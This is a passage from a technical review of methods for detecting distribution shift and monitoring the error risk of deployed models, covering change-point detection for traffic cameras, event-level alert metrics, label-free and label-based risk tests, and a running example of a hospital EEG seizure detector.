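Khalili and colleagues recorded longer regimes for STREAM-OOD, a monitor for traffic cameras. Their video covers 1,440 hours at 30 intersections in New York City, of which 739 hours are normal and 701 are OOD. The OOD hours form 679 events, which last from about 3 minutes to more than 12 hours and average about an hour. Some events are real changes, such as lasting rain, construction work or rare vehicles like forklifts. Others are artificial, including a partly covered lens and a tilted camera.

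According to Khalili and colleagues, the normal stretches between events often exceed five hours. But at most 147 stretches that long can fit in 739 hours, so most of the gaps between the 679 events must be shorter.

The monitor gives each video frame a novelty score and standardises it, so that $Z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the score of frame $t$ exceeds the ID average. The monitor then uses Bayesian online change-point detection, which tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of frames since the last change. It doesn't settle on one run length but assigns a probability to each. With every new frame, the current run either ends, with probability $H_t$, or becomes one frame longer:

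$$P(r_t=0\mid Z_{1:t})\propto\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_{t-1}\mid Z_{1:t-1})\,H_t\,P(Z_t\mid r_t=0),$$

$$P(r_t=r_{t-1}+1\mid Z_{1:t})\propto P(r_{t-1}\mid Z_{1:t-1})\,(1-H_t)\,P(Z_t\mid r_t).$$

The last factor in each line measures how well the new score fits a run of that length. Dividing the results by their sum turns them into probabilities. The probability $H_t$ is called the hazard.

Suppose the scores in a long normal run have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the hazard is 0.01, and two scores of 3 arrive. The average in a new regime is unknown, so we model it as a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 2.8. The first score raises the probability of a recent change to 16%, and the second raises it to 92%. This method needs no window length, because old scores stop mattering once the probability of a long run is small.

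A constant hazard of 0.01 implies that regimes last 100 frames on average, which is less than two minutes at one frame per second. The real events last about an hour. Khalili and colleagues replace the constant with a small neural network that estimates the hazard from the current score, its change since the last frame, a moving average of scores, and the state of a filter that controls updates to the ID reference. They trained the network on labels that mark where regimes begin and end.

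If the network raised the hazard to 0.2 in response to the first score of 3, the probability of a change would jump to 82% in a single frame. This is fast, but it counts the same score twice, in the hazard and in the fit, so the result isn't a true probability and one noisy frame could have too much influence.

### What the event measures count

Khalili and colleagues evaluate alerts by event instead of by frame. An alert is an unbroken stretch of flagged frames, and they use four measures:

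- Time to detect is the average number of frames from the start of an event to the first alert frame within it. An event that the monitor misses counts with its full length.
- False alarms per hour is the number of alerts that overlap no event, divided by the hours of normal video.
- Fragmentation is the average number of separate alerts that overlap an event. One is ideal.
- Stability is the average fraction of each event that alerts cover.

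In the hospital's stream, the children's clips run from 601 to 900. Suppose the monitor flags clips 350 to 355, 641 to 700 and 720 to 920. The time to detect is 40 clips, there is one false alarm in 15 hours of adult clips, the fragmentation is 2, and the stability is 80%. The flags on adult clips 901 to 920 do not count as a false alarm because they belong to an alert that overlaps the children's regime.

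This is a serious gap for stream labelling, because a monitor that raised an alert at the start and never cleared it would score perfectly on all four measures. Merging nearby alerts would also reduce false alarms and fragmentation, even if the merged alerts covered many more normal frames.

The sequential methods compare as follows:

| Method | Time to detect | False alarms per hour | Fragmentation |
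|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Fixed hazard, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned hazard is best on every measure. It mainly reduces false alarms and fragmented alerts, and its delay is only slightly shorter than the tuned version's. Khalili and colleagues also trained the network on 20 intersections and tested it on the other 10. The time to detect rose from 3.0 to 3.2, false alarms from 1.6 to 1.7 per hour and fragmentation from 1.3 to 1.4, while stability fell from 0.89 to 0.87. What the network learned about how scores behave at a change therefore seems to generalize, at least among cameras in one city.

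The figures for the 20 familiar intersections are identical to those for the learned hazard in the main comparison. That comparison may therefore have used the intersections from the training set, which would favour the learned version. None of these results have error bars.

The unit of delay is uncertain because the paper's appendix defines the time to detect in frames but gives the results without a unit or frame rate. At one frame per second, an average delay of 3 frames would be 3 seconds, which is remarkably fast for detecting rain or a new construction site. Missing a single hour-long event would add more than 5 frames to the average over 679 events, so the monitor could not have missed even one such event. The delays would be easier to believe if the frames were far apart or the unit were minutes, but the appendix gives no evidence for either. The figures can be used to rank the methods,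 but not to estimate how long a traffic department would wait for an alert.

At 1.6 false alerts per normal hour, the 739 normal hours would produce about 1,180 false alerts, compared with 679 real events. If the fragmentation of 1.3 alerts per event holds for all events, about 880 alerts would overlap a real event, so 57% of all alerts would be false. Almost half of the video in this collection is OOD, and the proportion of false alerts would be higher where events are rarer. A camera with one hour-long event per day would produce about 37 false alerts for each real event.

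Outside researchers can't check these results because the data are private. The learned hazard also needs examples of regime changes with labelled boundaries, which most new deployments lack. A hospital that had recorded only adults, for example, could not train the network. It could still use a fixed hazard, with somewhat more false alarms if its stream behaved like the cameras'.

### Monitors in live use

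All of these studies replay recordings or simulate streams. A search for reports from 2025 and 2026 on live monitoring in hospitals, industry and language-model services found none that gave measurements of both false alarms and detection delays.

The closest hospital example is *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. It combines an OOD score with control charts, which factories use to detect drift in a production process. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of images that were not chest X-rays rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The monitor detected the rise within two days, by which time only 6 to 10 of the wrong images would have arrived. Such fast detection is possible because other kinds of scan look very different from chest X-rays, and the score separated them with 99.5% accuracy. EEGs from adults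 and children overlap far more than these images do.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate in live use takes a long time. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate of one per week, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none in a given week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per week, the hospital would need about three weeks of adult recordings with no false alarms, and someone would have to confirm that every recording came from an adult.

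## Evidence on whether a detected shift means the model is failing

The rank test compares two sets of scores. It doesn't use the correct answers, so an alarm shows that the scores have changed but not that the model makes more mistakes. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error rate by more than its users can accept, and harmless otherwise. This gives four cases:

| | The monitor raises a flag | The monitor raises no flag |
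|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | The hospital can stop relying on the predictions | The model fails and nobody notices |
| Harmless shift | Staff investigate or retrain a model that still works | Nobody needs to do anything |

The test is judged on whether it detects shifts, so failing to flag a harmless shift counts as a miss, even though the hospital would prefer no flag. A shift in patients' ages can cause a lot of harm or only a little, as the seizure detectors in the opening section showed.

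A model can also start to fail when its inputs haven't shifted. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of a seizure, the correct labels for some EEGs change but the EEGs themselves don't, so no score computed from them will change either.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate a change in class proportions that can lower or raise a classifier's error rate. The two classes overlap, and the classifier is the best possible one when 25% of inputs belong to class 1. By their formula, it then gets 12.7% of inputs wrong. The inputs shift whether the share of class 1 falls or rises, but the error rate drops to 8.7% when the share is 10% and climbs to 26% when it is 75%.

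They also ran test martingales on this kind of data, using a score that used the true labels. In one slow drift, the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, which they count as harmless. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which is harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both, probably because the error rate rose by about 9 points each time and these martingales compare the stream with its own past instead of with the model's error rate before deployment.

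### Which changes a score reacts to

TRUST-LAPSE's audio experiment tests whether a score can remain unaffected by a harmless shift. Bhaskhar and colleagues trained a network to recognise the digits zero to nine in Google's Speech Commands dataset. The network also worked well on digits from the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, so a useful monitor should accept those recordings. It should flag the 25 other words in Google's dataset, such as "left" and "bird", because the network can only classify them as digits.

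Each AUROC was calculated twice, first counting the second dataset's digits as familiar and then counting them as OOD. A score that tracks what the network can handle should have a high AUROC in the first case and a low one in the second.

| Score | AUROC, second dataset's digits familiar | AUROC, second dataset's digits OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.621 | 0.818 |
| Entropy of the predicted probabilities | 0.611 | 0.821 |
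| Variation under random dropout | 0.644 | 0.821 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one covariance for all classes | 0.676 | 0.495 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, cosine similarity alone | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, distance alone | 0.728 | 0.502 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, both parts | 0.739 | 0.506 |

The confidence-based scores look better in the right-hand column, where flagging a digit that the network recognises counts as a success. The distance part of TRUST-LAPSE makes it resistant to the change of dataset, while its similarity part behaves like the confidence scores.

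The advantage is less clear on photographs. The network in that experiment had learned seven classes, including cars and trucks. Bhaskhar and colleagues argue that pickup trucks and streetcars from another dataset are similar enough to count as familiar, so the AUROC should be near 0.5. TRUST-LAPSE's AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.76. A simple confidence score, based on how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, did about as well, with 0.70 and 0.77.

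Pooling scores into windows makes this worse. With windows of 25, the AUROCs of 0.69 for pickup trucks and 0.76 for streetcars give expected z-statistics of about 2.3 and 3.1. A rank test at the 5% level would then flag roughly 63% of windows of only pickup trucks and 88% of windows of only streetcars.

How well the scores detect a shift also depends on the network. Bhaskhar and colleagues trained a weaker network, Kymatio, on the same Google digits. It reached 75% accuracy on new digits, compared with 85% for the original network. Kymatio's TRUST-LAPSE scores for digits and other words overlapped so much that they couldn't be used to flag the words.

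They then trained Kymatio on the much smaller Free Spoken Digit Dataset. Accuracy was 97% on new examples from that dataset but only 42% on Google's digits. This time the scores for Google's digits were clearly higher, so a monitor could have flagged the failure without labels. The shift between the same two datasets was therefore harmless in one direction and harmful in the other, which shows that the harm depends on what the network has learned as well as on how the data changed.

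Changing the window length can't fix a score that doesn't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. If a harmless shift moves the scores more than a harmful one, making the window four times as long doubles the expected test value for both, and the harmless shift still gives the larger value.

### Testing the running average of the error

The direct alternative is to monitor the model's errors. Researchers choose a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and call its expected value the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average over the stream so far:

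$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}R_i,\qquad H_0:\ \bar R_t\le R_0+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

Here $R_i$ is the risk at step $i$, $R_0$ is the risk on in-distribution (ID) data and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in risk that users will tolerate. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on $R_0$ from labelled ID data and a lower confidence bound on $\bar R_t$ from labelled stream data. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$.

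The guarantee holds even if the distribution drifts, as long as the samples are independent. The method needs true labels for at least some of the stream, and these may arrive late.

On MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial distortions, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the distortions, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. They also tested three strengths of fog on small photographs, using a model that gave a set of possible labels and a loss of 1 if the set left out the correct one. Only the thickest fog consistently raised this loss by more than the permitted 5 points. A monitor for any change in the inputs might have raised an alarm for all of these distortions.

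A running average responds slowly to a late shift. Suppose the hospital's detector is wrong on 10% of adult clips and 30% of children's clips, and the tolerance is 5 points. If 600 adult clips come first, the running risk passes 15% only after 200 children's clips, and if 6,000 come first, only after 2,000. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so even a perfect test would raise no alarm.

One remedy is to start a new test at every sample and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with an average run length of at least $1/\delta$, so an average of 10,000 samples between false alarms requires $\delta=0.0001$ for each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk.

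### Testing the risk at each step

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. If $z_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb{E}[z_t\mid\text{past}]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } t.$$

The method is a test martingale that bets on losses instead of ranks. Its wealth is

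$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

and it raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a stake $\lambda$ of 2, a correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 2.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 1. The program sets the stake to zero when recent losses average less than $\varepsilon$, so it loses little wealth while the model works well.

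The method needs a label after every prediction, but the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, and the samples don't have to be independent. This is attractive for EEGs, but the null hypothesis can be false even when the long-run error rate is below 10%. If errors come in bursts, the risk just after an error may be above 10%. An alarm would then be correct under this definition, though perhaps not one the hospital wanted.

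In one experiment, the monitored system was an OOD detector for photographs. Its loss was 1 when it flagged a familiar photograph or accepted an OOD one, and the share of OOD photographs rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. An alarm based on the plain running average of losses tracked the true risk well but gave too many false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to raise an alarm, and the product formula above was the fastest of them.

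Timans and colleagues found the same pattern on satellite images that changed naturally over five years. The model's loss fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply, so time alone was a poor indicator of whether the model was performing worse.

### Using a few true labels and many artificial ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to reduce the need for labels. They keep the running-risk null hypothesis, but a second model supplies artificial labels for inputs without true ones. At each step, the estimated risk is

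$$\hat R=\eta\,\hat R_{\text{unlabelled}}^{\text{artificial}}+\hat R_{\text{labelled}}^{\text{true}}-\eta\,\hat R_{\text{labelled}}^{\text{artificial}}.$$

The last two terms correct the errors of the second model. For example, suppose $\eta=1$ and the artificial labels imply a 12% error rate on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs they imply 14%, but the true rate is 20%. The estimate is then $12+20-14=18\%$. Such estimates are correct on average however bad the artificial labels are, and good labels make them less noisy. The program chooses $\eta$ from past data and relies less on the artificial labels when they are poor.

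The method has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as the fully labelled version and needs no assumption about the second model's accuracy. In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm, true and artificial labels | Alarm, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
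| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

A method that used no true labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. On the language task, better artificial labels led to earlier alarms, with the average alarm at step 509 for the weakest labelling model and step 450 for the strongest.

The artificial labels cut the delay modestly, by about a fifth on photographs and an eighth on the language task. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most experiments, far above the usual 5%. If the hospital's clips arrived one per minute, 160 steps of 16 clips would take about 43 hours.

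### Estimating performance without current labels

Without current labels, an estimate of the model's performance has to rely on assumptions about what changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. They recreate both on older, labelled data and measure how well the model performs on the altered data.

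They recreate a change in population by giving more weight to the kinds of example that have become more common, and they recreate a fault by applying it to the labelled data. For instance, if an EEG machine stopped recording one electrode, the hospital could blank that channel in labelled recordings and count the detector's errors.

The same shift can affect a model differently depending on its cause. One model predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because customers lose interest or because a database fault replaces their listening history with zeros. After a real change in behaviour, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to within 0.01. After the database fault, its estimate was off by 0.16, a larger error than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

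Recreating both causes generally gave the best estimates. Across 12 datasets with missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. Exceptions included loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change was slightly better.

The method can also help decide which fault to repair. In a 12-week example with the music service, a database fault affected many customers in week 6, but fixing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A different fault, in how the system recorded payment types, mattered more. However, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the proportion of customers leaving nearly doubled.

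Leest and colleagues added the faults artificially and mostly assumed that engineers had identified them correctly. The method estimates performance but has no false-alarm guarantee, and it requires labelled examples that resemble the new population. If the hospital's labelled recordings are all from adults, reweighting cannot make them representative of children.

### Early warnings and slow confirmation

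The main advantage of score monitoring is speed. With the EEG score, a window of 50 would flag the children after about 21 to 25 clips. If a specialist reads each day's recordings the next morning, the children's five-hour visit will be over before an error monitor receives its first label. Score monitoring can also warn about unfamiliar patients before the model makes a serious mistake.

A shift detector can take up staff time with each harmless shift, and repeated unnecessary alarms may lead staff to ignore a necessary one. An error monitor avoids most of those alarms, but it can't raise an alarm until errors have occurred and somebody has found them.

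The hospital could use the score to decide when to ask for labels. After a flag, a specialist would read a random sample of the flagged clips, and the hospital would test whether the model's error rate on them exceeds 10%. With the betting method, the best fixed stake and $\delta=0.1$, confirming this would take about 15 labels if the true rate were 30%, but about 190, most of the 300 children's clips, if it were 15%.
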